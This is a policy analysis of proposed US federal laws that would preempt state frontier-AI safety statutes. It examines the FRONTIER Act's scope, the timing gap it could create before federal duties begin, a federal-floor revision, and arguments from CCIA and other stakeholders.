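Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a three-year limit on state AI laws in June 2026 in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the current floor of state rules into "a federal ceiling".

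The FRONTIER Act's clause covers fewer subjects but has no time limit. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target.

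The wording may not fully achieve that. The main control in SB 53 is the duty of a company to follow its own framework, which concerns conduct, while the bill's first category covers only the disclosure of information. California could argue that a company must still keep its promises even if the state can no longer make it publish them. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but a court would start with the text. The word "new" could cause a similar dispute, because a state could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acted is not new.

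Timing is a more practical problem. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apparently take effect on the day the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the state duties might end that day and the federal ones might not begin until 1 March 2028. For up to a year, no government could penalise a large developer for lacking a framework on biological weapons. Congress could fix this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties start.

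Under the bill, states would keep their general laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on statutes that apply to every business. State attorneys general could also opt in to enforcing much of the federal act.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal law. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

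A federal floor would require a way to compare state and federal laws. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident and the bill as introduced allows 72 hours, so the stricter federal deadline would replace California's. Audits are harder to compare because the federal assessor would judge whether safeguards are adequate, which Illinois' auditor does not do, but would assess only very large developers. Congress would need to specify whether to compare whole statutes or individual duties, and who makes the comparison.

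Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states and warns that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow, and the estimate covers state AI laws of every kind.

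The argument that state laws are inconsistent is weak for the three frontier laws, which share their main definitions and thresholds and do not impose their framework duties on small businesses. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, still thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Biological risk is the clearest example, since an infectious disease would spread beyond the state where the developer broke its promises. National rules would make sense if they were at least as strong as the state duties they replaced. Anthropic wrote in June that without a strong federal law, states "should retain full authority to legislate".
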